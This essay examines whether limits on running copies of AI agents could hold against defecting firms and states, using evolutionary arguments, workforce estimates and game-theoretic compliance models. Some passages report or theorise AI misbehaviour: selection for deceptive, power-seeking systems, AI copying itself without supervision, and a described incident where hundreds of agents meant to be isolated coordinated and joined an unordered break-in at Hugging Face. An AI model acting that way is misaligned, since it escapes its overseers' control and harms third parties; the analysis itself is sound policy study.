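# Could limits on copying AI agents survive firms and states that break them?

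## What is a limit on AI copying, and why does it matter whether everyone keeps it?

A limit on AI copying, or copy limit, is a rule that caps how many copies of an AI model a company or state may run at once. A copy, or instance, is one running process of the model that does its own work. For example, one copy might draft a contract while another, started from the same files, tests software. The rule could cap the number of copies directly, or cap the computing work or chips they need.

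Human workforces grow slowly because a firm has to find each new engineer, and a country that relies on births waits about twenty years for new workers. To add another copy of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own using tools such as a browser or code editor), a firm needs only spare computing capacity on a chip. An actor that copies freely may therefore outgrow one that has accepted a limit, which gives the limited actor a reason to wonder how long it should keep to the limit.

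### From one set of files to many copies

A trained AI model is a set of files, mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. Training is the calculation that sets the weights, and inference is running the finished model to do work. Ordinary inference doesn't change the files, so any number of copies can run from them, and each copy starts with everything the model learned in training.

Hardware limits how many copies of a model can run at once. To run a model, a chip or group of chips must hold its weights in memory. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. The most common version of Nvidia's H100 AI chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so that model needs two. Once the weights are loaded, the same two chips can run many copies, because they can apply the same weights to many tasks in one batch. But each copy also needs some memory for its own task and a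 share of the chips' computing capacity. Past a certain number, the copies slow one another down or no longer fit in memory, and the owner needs more chips.

Chips in turn need electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them at full load take seven megawatts, not counting cooling. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the AI computing capacity of one H100. The conversion is rough, since a newer chip may do arithmetic twice as fast without having twice the memory, but it gives a single unit for a mixed stock of hardware.

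Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), do not expect hardware to limit the number of AI copies for long, because manufacturers can quickly build more hardware as long as its output covers the cost of making it. A population of digital minds, their term for AI systems that might have experiences or interests of their own, could then grow exponentially or faster until some other constraint stopped it. Changes that take human populations centuries could happen within a fraction of one lifetime. An owner can also delete an old copy and immediately replace it with the newest version, so the makeup of the population can change as quickly as its size.

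### The case for a limit

The main argument for restraint is older than today's AI systems. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, examined what unchecked competition might do to a population that can copy itself at will. He used the example of uploads, hypothetical human minds that run as software after a detailed scan of the brain. A copied upload needs no childhood, so the population could double in days or less, faster than any economy could keep up with. Bostrom notes that even if colonists spread through space in all directions at the speed of light, they would add resources only at a rate proportional to the square of the elapsed time. Unrestricted copying can increase the population exponentially, which would eventually outpace that growth in resources.

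It then matters which types multiply faster, because those types come to make up more of the population, whether or not anybody likes them. This process is called selection. If a type starts as one copy in a thousand and doubles every month while the other 999 copies stay as they are, it is the majority after ten months.

Bostrom worries about what the faster types might lack. In one of his scenarios, uploads hand over more and more of their mental functions to specialised modules because this makes them more efficient, until their society is rich and intricate but nobody in it is conscious. In the other, the workers are still conscious but do nothing except drudgery, since games, friendship and music no longer help anyone to compete. Bostrom doesn't predict either outcome, but he argues that nothing guarantees a better one. Those who keep their leisure might also lose the competition without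 dying out, if their numbers hold steady while their share of the world's wealth keeps shrinking.

Bostrom thinks we cannot keep the dangerous types from arising, because some people alive today would happily copy themselves many times over and give up leisure to do so. The alternative is to change the conditions under which types multiply, through taxes, subsidies or bans. A copy limit is one such rule. But a country that imposes such rules on itself gives up output, so selection between countries favors those that don't. The restrained countries dwindle or drop their rules, possibly as soon as they foresee falling behind.

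Bostrom therefore concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could keep evolution in check. The term covers more than world government. A stable alliance of leading powers would count, and so would a widely shared moral code that provided for its own enforcement. By that definition, a treaty that its members reliably enforced might be enough, so the argument leaves some hope for copy limits. Bostrom also warns that a singleton could turn out to be an oppressive regime that is both global and permanent.

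The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel guesses in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025) that a single defector, an actor that breaks a limit it has accepted, may be enough to restart the competition. Once one lineage reproduces exponentially, he reasons, even those with no interest in reproduction have to compete with it for resources. He allows that the competition might be friendly, since evolution often rewards cooperation. But he does not consider whether the others could stop the lineage while it is still small, and a copy limit's survival depends almost entirely on whether they can.

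In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks applied the evolutionary argument to AI systems themselves. He argued that they meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents. There are many AI systems, some do better than others, and developers carry features of the successful ones into later ones. Hendrycks expects firms and governments to adopt whichever agents help them beat their rivals, and he expects those agents to be deceptive, power-seeking and only weakly bound by moral rules. Selection would then favour systems that work against human interests, even if nobody set out to build one.

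Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, grant that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows, because the conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Natural selection is blind and mostly favors animals that look after themselves. Dog breeders, however, have often killed aggressive animals or kept them from breeding, and many breeds are meek and obedient as a result. AI developers, like breeders, decide which systems to release and which to scrap. They also borrow ideas from competitors and deliberately redesign whole systems, whereas nature makes small random changes. The more foresight goes into the process, the less Darwinian it is. Boudry and Friederich think competition between firms need not undermine this deliberate selection, pointing out that flying and nuclear power both became much safer over the decades.

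The objection works well against the claim that AI systems will turn selfish by default, but it is weaker as a reason to relax. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that breeders have also produced fighting dogs. An army that selects AI systems for lethality will likewise get lethal ones. In discussing aviation, they give part of the credit to national and international regulation, so the example supports rules that bind all competitors at once. They also admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors, because it has far more uses and its engineers understand it less well.

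They accept one part of Hendrycks's warning outright. If AI systems began to copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing time and money, they would have gone feral, like domestic animals that breed in the wild, and this could gravely endanger human societies. People therefore have to stay in charge of which systems get copied.

Bostrom's point about rival powers also holds, because it does not depend on AI being selfish. Even if every copy did exactly what its owner wanted, an owner with ten times as many copies would have ten times the workforce, though not necessarily ten times the results. Owners would therefore still compete to have the most copies, and a copy limit would have to withstand that competition even if every AI system were safe.

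### Earlier proposals to regulate the reproduction of digital minds

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson expected fast and cheap copying to lower wages and make the Darwinian evolution of human values a powerful force again. He still favoured accepting uploads, because total wealth should rise and everyone could in principle end up better off. This remains the most serious case against a copy limit. Useful copies produce things, so a cap on copies also limits output, and actors are tempted to break the cap to gain that lost output.

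Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that selection would favour groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups might override human values, though he thought their internal coordination could also help solve global coordination problems.

The closest thing to a copy limit in this literature comes from a thought experiment by Shulman and Bostrom, in which people could pour garden debris into a reactor and have a baby every few minutes. Societies would probably restrict the practice, they write, because a few people could otherwise create enormous numbers of children they couldn't support and bankrupt any welfare system. A government might require parents to post a bond that covers the child's needs, or hand out reproductive permits under a quota, though they don't say how large the quota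 would be. If people could duplicate themselves, societies would also need a rule to keep elections from going to whoever could afford the most clones, such as making people share their voting power with their copies. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that if such rules would be acceptable for humans who could reproduce like this, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds.

Bostrom and Shulman went further in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), a list of claims they offer for discussion without confidently endorsing them. They write that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either change one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the production of such minds. They add that a universal basic income would need limits on reproduction in the short run. Rules would also have to prevent the creation of minds whose lives would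 go badly, because a profit-seeking firm may lack a parent's sympathies. These measures would be quite intrusive, since authorities would need to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could hold such minds, including privately owned computers. The essay *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* gives another reason to limit the creation of digital minds. If they have a right to legal protection, a state can protect only so many of them.

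These schemes assume a legislature, an office to issue permits, and a court to punish anyone who copies without one. Rival states share no such office or court. For them, Bostrom and Shulman raise the possibility of "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement. Two states that distrust each other might build one together, or one might design it and the other inspect it. Joint construction fails if one side can hide a flaw that the other can't find. Many uses would also require AI at or above the human level, so treaty bots are of little help to anyone who wants a limit before such systems exist.

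As of late 2026, no law or treaty in force appears to cap how many AI copies an actor may run, though it is hard to rule out every national regulation. The closest proposals would cap training or chips. Most of the formal work on whether an AI agreement could hold is about those caps, and its results should be applied to limits on copying only with care.

### Four ways a limit can fail

Suppose a group of states agreed on a copy limit anyway. The most direct way it could fail is for one state to break it openly. Its government announces that the limit no longer binds it and starts running more copies on its idle chips. The other states know at once, but they have limited time to respond. This breakout time runs from the first violation until the violator has an advantage that the others can no longer undo. If they take longer than that to respond, they will be too late, even though they knew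 about the breach from the start.

A state can also break the limit in secret. It might run more copies than it admits to on chips that inspectors know about, or run extra copies on hidden chips. The others then lose part of the breakout time before they notice, and they can use only what remains, which is called the response window. If the breakout time is nine months and they discover the violation after seven, they have two months to agree on what happened and respond.

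When a firm breaks the limit under domestic law, the problem looks more familiar, because its government has police and courts and can seize the hardware. But the government has to be willing to act, and one that profits from the extra copies may not look very hard. Other states will have trouble telling whether such a government is a lax regulator or is cheating through its companies.

The limit can also fail without anyone breaking it. A state that never joined, a non-member, can increase its share of the world's copies while the members keep to the limit. Perfect inspections among the members would not slow it down, and they cannot punish it for breaking a promise it never made. They can offer it something to join, put pressure on it, try to block its access to chips, or abandon the limit and start making more copies of their own.

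## How much does an actor gain by running more copies than its rivals?

How much a country loses by keeping to a copy limit depends on how many copies its rivals can run and what those copies get done. No AI company publishes how many copies it could run, so analysts estimate the number from chips and usage.

### How many workers fit on a company's chips

In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy. It divided the number of tokens that OpenAI's models produce in a day by the number that a human worker processes in a working day. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, roughly three quarters of an English word.

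Epoch estimated the first number in two ways. One used hardware: OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference, and its model GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion arithmetic operations per token, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The other used ChatGPT's traffic of about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, plus a quarter more for business customers who reach the model through their own software, that gives 20 trillion. Epoch settled on a median of 19 trillion.

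Epoch assumed that people think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing OpenAI's daily tokens by that figure gives about 80 million workers. But GPT-5 often needs more tokens than a person for the same job. On software tasks that take a human an hour, it typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, and on that basis OpenAI could deploy only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch combined the two approaches into a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

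Even that very wide interval covers only tasks that AI can already do. If GPT-5 fails at a job every time, 7 million digital workers will fail at it too. The estimate also depends heavily on the method. Some earlier studies divided a firm's computing capacity by the estimated capacity of a human brain, which would give OpenAI only about 100,000 workers.

A digital worker is a measure of output, not a copy. If each copy wrote 50 tokens a second, a speed chosen for illustration, producing 19 trillion tokens a day would take about 4.4 million copies running at once. At twice the speed, half as many copies would do the same work.

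OpenAI has added many chips since. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for the company at the end of 2025, and estimates that about half of its computing that year went to inference. If nothing else had changed, the 7 million workers would have become about 13 million. Google DeepMind had about 1.58 million H100-equivalents, and the uncertainty is large enough that it may have been ahead. Anthropic had 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab about a million and SpaceXAI 615,000. By these estimates, the largest of the five labs had less than three times the capacity of the smallest.

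The world had much more computing capacity than these labs used. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running if buyers take three months to install them, or 12 million if they take six. The five labs together probably used less than half. If all 16 million ran a model like GPT-5 as efficiently as OpenAI did, they would amount to roughly 230 million digital workers by Epoch's conversion. No single actor could do this, because the chips have many owners and other uses. But a government that took over the chips on its territory could run far more copies than any lab does now.

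### Work that splits and work that has to wait

Extra copies help most when a job splits into parts that don't depend on one another. A thousand copies can check a thousand software packages for flaws in the time one copy takes to check one. Extra copies also help when each attempt at a problem might fail. If each copy has a 1% chance of finding the solution and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% with a hundred copies and 98% with four hundred. However, copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real odds are worse. Someone also has to be able to recognise the right answer.

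This makes cyberattacks a good use for a large fleet of agents. An attacker needs only one way in, can search many systems at once, and can usually tell when an attempt has worked. Defenders can use copies to look for the same flaws, but they still have to install the repairs without breaking anything. The gain from extra copies varies more in military work. Copies could sift satellite images in parallel. They could also steer drones, but once every drone has a copy, adding more copies helps little without more drones.

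Most projects also contain steps that have to happen in order. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives the resulting limit on speed. If a share *s* of the work can't be split, then *n* workers finish it 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*) times as fast as one. If a tenth of the work can't be split, four copies are 3.1 times as fast as one, a hundred are 9.2 times as fast, and even a million are less than ten times as fast.

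Human review is one such step. At Anthropic, human code review has become the new bottleneck, according to The Decoder. A firm could skip these checks, so a reckless violator might gain more than a careful one from the same number of copies.

Running more copies doesn't shorten every delay. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* relays two of Anthropic's examples: even a self-improving AI would have to wait decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use, and it couldn't hold an election earlier than the constitution allows. A country with ten times as many copies as its rivals might design ten times as many drugs and still have to wait just as long for trial results.

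### Four times the copies, twice the speed

Suppose research speed rises with the square root of effort, and one firm runs four times as many copies as its rival. It then does research twice as fast. After a year it has results that its rival will need another year to reach, and each further month adds a month to that lead. To work four times as fast as its rival, it would need sixteen times as many copies.

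*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, assumes something close to this. It models research speed as labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by computing for experiments to the power 0.45. If everyone at a lab worked four times as fast, research would go about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood attributes roughly a third of AI progress to bigger training runs, which faster staff wouldn't affect, so overall AI progress would go about 1.75 times as fast. The exponents are guesses, and Redwood finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 for labour at least somewhat plausible. Across that range, the research speed-up runs from 1.5 to 2.6 times.

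Redwood's calculation is about faster workers, though, and extra copies are more workers, which Redwood considers much less useful. Four mathematicians can't finish a proof in a quarter of the time if every step builds on the one before. Even the square root may therefore overstate the gain from extra copies.

A lab with a fixed stock of chips gains even less from running more copies, because copies and experiments compete for the same chips. Suppose a lab raises the share of its chips that run copies from 10% to 40% and uses the rest for experiments. It now has four times as many copies, but experiments have lost a third of their chips, so by Redwood's formula its research goes at most 1.8 times as fast. If the share rises from 20% to 80%, experiments lose three quarters of their chips, and research speeds up by only about 15%. A violator that only moves chips from experiments to copies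 may therefore gain little in AI research. It gains more if it can also bring in chips from outside.

### When the copies pay for more copies

An actor's lead can grow over time if its output is proportional to its number of copies and it spends part of that output on chips to run more. Suppose an actor starts with four times as many copies as its rival and doubles them every year this way. Its lead stays fourfold if the rival reinvests at the same rate, but grows to eightfold after one year and 32-fold after three if a copy limit keeps the rival's number of copies fixed. How quickly an actor could double its copies in practice depends on chip supply, electricity and money, which a later section covers.

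A slightly more general model shows when a lead lasts. The number of copies, *N*, grows by *k* × *N*^*a* a year, where *a* measures how strongly existing copies help to produce new ones. *N* is counted in multiples of the smaller actor's starting number, and *k* is 0.1. The larger actor starts with four times as many copies, and both are free to grow.

| Returns to extra copies | Lead at the start | Lead after two years |
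|---|---|---|
| Square root (*a* = 1/2) | 4 to 1 | 3.6 to 1 |
| Proportional (*a* = 1) | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Increasing (*a* = 2) | 4 to 1 | 16 to 1 |

With square-root returns, the smaller actor slowly catches up because each new copy does more for it than for the leader. With increasing returns, the leader pulls away, and after two and a half years the formula gives it infinitely many copies, though in reality it would run out of factories or electricity first. A smaller actor that obeys a copy limit can't grow while the violator does, so the gap widens even with square-root returns, where the smaller actor would otherwise catch up.

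Economists disagree about which row of the table would describe an economy run by AI. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* examined the theory that fast enough automation would bring increasing returns, because the economy could then produce its own workers. The study found explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain, partly because a few tasks that nobody can automate might hold everything else back.

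### What large fleets achieved in 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on a large group of AI agents working together. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic rated their contribution on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

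People can inspect only a tiny part of what such a fleet does. Mint reports that the agents made more than a billion decisions in August, all of which passed through an automated monitor. A second automated system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a human.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

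Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model estimated that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be unassisted, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if the whole staff worked 12 times as fast, AI progress would be only about 2.9 times as fast by Redwood's formula, because experiments and training runs would still take computing time.

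METR's estimate also has weaknesses. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when models from other labs are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress, defined as two years' worth of improvement at the earlier pace within one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it. In August, the company estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already met the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing that it had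 met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Anthropic hasn't shown publicly that progress has already stayed at double the earlier pace.

None of this isolates the value of running more copies. Claude improved while Anthropic increased its use of Claude, and either change could have sped up the research. Separating the two effects would require running the same research programme with the same model at several fleet sizes, and no company appears to have published such a test. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

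An actor that runs more copies may not gain in proportion, partly because agents still need human help. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed human intervention, Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026). If a thousand agents worked on six-hour tasks and half the tasks needed help once, staff would have to step in about 80 times an hour. Ten times as many agents would need ten times the help.

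Agents can also organise themselves, though not always as their owner wants. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The incident is evidence that hundreds of agents can work together on a real target without a human organising them, but we can't tell from it whether 70 agents would have done the same. It is also hard to count those copies as an advantage for OpenAI, since it never ordered the attack.

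### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

If extra copies bring increasing returns, the leader might end up with nearly the whole world economy. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a self-described speculative essay from the research organisation Forethought, explores how this could happen for the country that leads in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI and robots that can replace human labour. The essay does not discuss copy limits, but a copy limit would interrupt its main mechanism. An economy that can use its output to make more workers, who then produce more output, may grow faster as it gets bigger. The country that starts out largest would then pull away, as in the last row of the table above, until it produced more than 99% of world output.

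Trade is the first obstacle, because the United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the other countries could form a trading bloc three times its size and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output, either alone or with allies. Forethought thinks the United States could pass half through AI, and points out that it and its allies together already produce more than that. Going alone would still reduce a country's output, since no single country can make advanced chips without foreign suppliers. Forethought replies that a country whose economy doubles every year, or even faster, would soon make up for a temporary loss.

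The essay gives more weight to the spread of technology. Countries behind the frontier can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. A leader that sells access to its AI lets others train their own models on its answers. Its AI would also be most profitable when combined with factories and workers abroad. For example, American AI might direct workers in a German factory to build better robots, which would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block very lucrative sales by its own companies. Forethought concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading.

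A commenter under the LessWrong version of the essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, thinks the barrier is lower. Once AI systems do all the sensitive research, no human employee knows enough to leak it and no human spy can get a job there. Even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and no one attacked it or cut off its trade. This assumes the owner can keep its AI systems from leaking. OpenAI had trouble keeping its agents apart in July, which is a reason to doubt that assumption, at least for present systems.

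Forethought also thinks it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a single company could overtake everyone else. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and would then have to build up physical capital before it lost the monopoly. The world has about $400 trillion of productive capital, so a company that began with $1 trillion and had nine months would have to double its capital every month. Forethought originally expected that, soon after general AI arrives, capital would take about a year to double. It later judged faster doubling more plausible because it expected the company to have AI well beyond the level of general AI by then.

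Even a temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that took most of the solar system's energy would have an enormous reserve for later growth. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of these resources without the others intervening.

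The essay assumes AI that replaces physical as well as mental labour. This is its weakest point for anyone worried about copy limits, because current copies mostly do work on a computer. Until robots can build factories, a country with ten times as many copies would still need human workers, machines and raw materials to turn its ideas into goods. Even so, governments already take the idea of such a divergence seriously. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising nations pulled away from the others, and sets out a policy of American AI dominance. A government that expects AI to have a similar effect has a reason to leave a copy limit early, even if that expectation turns out to be wrong.

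### When extra copies are decisive, useful or nearly worthless

Extra copies could be decisive if they help produce more copies, doubling their number at least doubles the rate of production, and rivals can neither grow as fast nor copy the results. They could be decisive much sooner if a single attack can settle the contest. If the larger fleet is first to find a flaw that lets it disable its rival's data centres, it doesn't matter that the rival would have found the same flaw a month later.

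When only part of the work can be divided among copies and experiments need scarce chips, extra copies help, but rivals still have time to react. If progress grows with the square root of the number of copies, a violator with four times as many copies as its rivals moves twice as fast, so after nine months it is nine months ahead. That lead may be worth a great deal of money, but rivals can stop it from growing by running as many copies, and they can copy some of the violator's results. AI research at Anthropic seems to fit this case for now. Its use of tens of thousands of agents coincided with roughly a doubling of progress, and people still supervised the work. This could change quickly if AI takes over the remaining human steps. METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that finding, Infobae notes.

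Extra copies add almost nothing when the model can't do the job or when the work has to wait for something else, such as a clinical trial or a new factory. A rival with a better model may then beat an actor running many more copies. Extra copies also add little when their owner has to take the chips from experiments that its research depends on.

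## Is keeping the limit an equilibrium?

The more an actor can gain from extra copies, the more tempted it is to break a copy limit, but its choice also depends on what it expects others to do. Game theorists call a set of choices an equilibrium if no actor can do better by changing only its own choice. If joint compliance is an equilibrium, each actor will keep to the limit out of self-interest, as long as it expects the others to do the same.

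### Four outcomes for two states

Suppose two rival states have accepted a copy limit. Each must choose whether to comply or break out, without seeing the other's choice. In each cell below, state A's payoff comes first.

| | B complies | B breaks out |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | *C*, *C* | *S*, *T* |
| **A breaks out** | *T*, *S* | *R*, *R* |

Each state gets *C* if both comply and *R* if both break out and race openly. A state that breaks out alone gets *T* (for temptation), and a state that complies alone gets *S* (for sucker).

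If *T* > *C* > *R* > *S*, this is the prisoner's dilemma. A does better by breaking out whether B complies (because *T* > *C*) or breaks out (because *R* > *S*). The same is true for B, so both break out and get *R*, even though both would have preferred *C*.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, the economist Li Gan (2026) gives these payoffs illustrative values: *T* is 3.2, *C* is 2.5, *R* is 1.0 and *S* is 0.6. The paper is about two countries pausing research on more capable AI, not about limits on copies. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control is worth another 4, which a country gets in full if it advances alone and which the two otherwise split evenly. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A country that advances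 alone therefore gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2, while a joint pause gives each country 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5.

### When fear makes compliance worthwhile

If the chance of catastrophe after a lone breakout were 35% instead of 20%, *T* would fall to 2.45, just below *C*, and a state that trusted its rival to comply would have no reason to break out. Joint compliance would then be an equilibrium, but so would joint racing, since neither state would want to be the only one complying. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt.

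How much trust this takes depends on how far *T* falls. With a 35% chance of catastrophe, a state should comply only if it is at least 92% sure that the other will. With a 40% chance, it needs to be only 67% sure. So a state that is barely deterred from breaking out alone will still break out if it has a modest suspicion that the other will.

AI executives sometimes talk as if they were in an assurance game. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would back a pause if all his competitors were sure to join, and he answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, takes the exchange to suggest that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. But a firm in a prisoner's dilemma would give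 the same answer, because it too would prefer joint restraint to an open race. We can't tell from the answers whether either firm would keep to a pause if it could secretly break it.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh work out how much danger it takes to change the game between two firms developing AI. Each firm chooses how fast to develop, while society's ability to handle AI safely improves at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm passes that safe level, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The risk generally rises as the leader moves further past the safe level, though in the simplest case it stays the same. A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own progress and shrinks at a lower rate β with its rival's. Slowing from top speed to the safe pace therefore lowers a firm's profit growth by (1 − *g*)(α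 − β) if its rival also slows down, and by (1 − *g*)α if its rival doesn't.

In that simplest case, racing is an equilibrium and restraint is not if the disaster rate is below the loss from slowing down together. The reverse is true if the rate is above the loss from slowing down alone. Between those two values, both are equilibria. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, the boundaries are disaster rates of 0.5 and 1 per unit of time.

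In this model, the danger depends on how capable the best system is, not on how many copies are running. The result applies to a copy limit only if extra copies are dangerous, for example because people can no longer supervise them. If extra copies are profitable and harmless, nobody has a safety reason to comply, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

### How likely must a violator be to get caught?

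Inspections can make compliance an equilibrium even if *T* stays above *C*. Suppose state B complies and has a probability *p* of catching a breach in time, meaning within the response window. B then starts running more copies too, and the violator gets *R*. If B catches the breach too late or not at all, the violator gets *T*. Complying is at least as good as breaking out if

*pR* + (1 − *p*)*T* ≤ *C*, or *p* ≥ (*T* − *C*)/(*T* − *R*).

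The numerator is what a violator gains by getting away with it, and the denominator is what it loses by being caught. With Gan's values, the fraction is 0.7/2.2, so a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter a violation.

The required chance rises steeply if breaking out becomes more attractive. It also rises if compliance becomes more costly, and a copy limit could be more costly than Gan's pause. The pause stops research but lets companies keep serving customers, whereas a copy limit could reduce that business too. The middle row below assumes that each state loses 0.5 from the lost output.

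| Case | *T* | *C* | *R* | Chance of timely detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's values | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 32% |
| Compliance also costs 0.5 in lost output | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 55% |
| Breaking out alone is worth far more | 10 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 83% |

The test depends on what the would-be violator believes. If a government thinks *T* is 10, a 32% chance of getting caught won't stop it, even if its advisers are wrong about what the copies could do. The test also assumes that governments care only about the average outcome. Deterring a leader who enjoys a gamble, or who expects to lose power anyway, may take a higher chance of detection.

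Passing the test doesn't make the other side safe, either. At the 32% threshold, a state that breaks out anyway succeeds 68% of the time. A government that thinks its survival is at stake will probably want much better than a 32% chance of stopping it.

### Does it help to play the game many times?

States keep or break a limit every month, not just once, so a violator might lose more later than it gains now. Suppose each side complies until it sees a breach, then races forever, a strategy known as a grim trigger. Let δ be the weight that a state gives to a payoff one period from now, relative to the same payoff today. Complying forever is worth *C*/(1 − δ). Breaking out is worth *T* once and *R* from then on, or *T* + δ*R*/(1 − δ). Compliance is at least as good if

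δ ≥ (*T* − *C*)/(*T* − *R*).

This is the same fraction as in the inspection game, but in the repeated game a violator weighs *T* against *R* by how much it cares about the future instead of by its chance of getting caught. With Gan's values, a state needs to value next period's payoff at only 32% of today's, and most governments are more patient than that if a period lasts a month or a year.

This assumes the victim can still punish the violator. If the violator wins the contest, it keeps *T* in every later period, and patience makes breaking the limit more attractive. Suppose the violator wins with probability *z* and a race follows otherwise. The condition for keeping the limit becomes δ(1 − *z*) ≥ (*T* − *C*)/(*T* − *R*). With Gan's values, no amount of patience can sustain the limit once *z* exceeds 68%. If *T* is 10, that threshold falls to 17%.

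Gan therefore does not rely on repetition. The game covers a single round of decisions, and a breakout that goes unanswered is final. Gan thinks regular renewal could make cooperation easier but does not model it.

Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms see each other's progress immediately, a grim trigger can sustain restraint in their middle range of danger, provided both firms prefer joint restraint to joint racing. If firms can hide progress for a fixed time, restraint in this range holds only if the delay stays below a maximum. Restraint fails at any delay if the danger is lower, and can survive any delay if it is higher. A company can run extra copies internally without releasing anything, so its rivals would also see a breach of a copy limit only after a delay.

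### What the two sides will pay for monitoring

Detection costs money, and each side can refuse to join if it costs too much. In Gan's model, both countries pay for a monitoring system that uncovers a breach at an average rate of *m* findings a month. The chance of at least one finding within a response window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). To deter a breach, *m* must be at least

ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)]/*w*.

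With Gan's payoffs and a 12-month window, this comes to 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. That wait is much longer than the window, but there is still a 32% chance of a finding within the 12 months.

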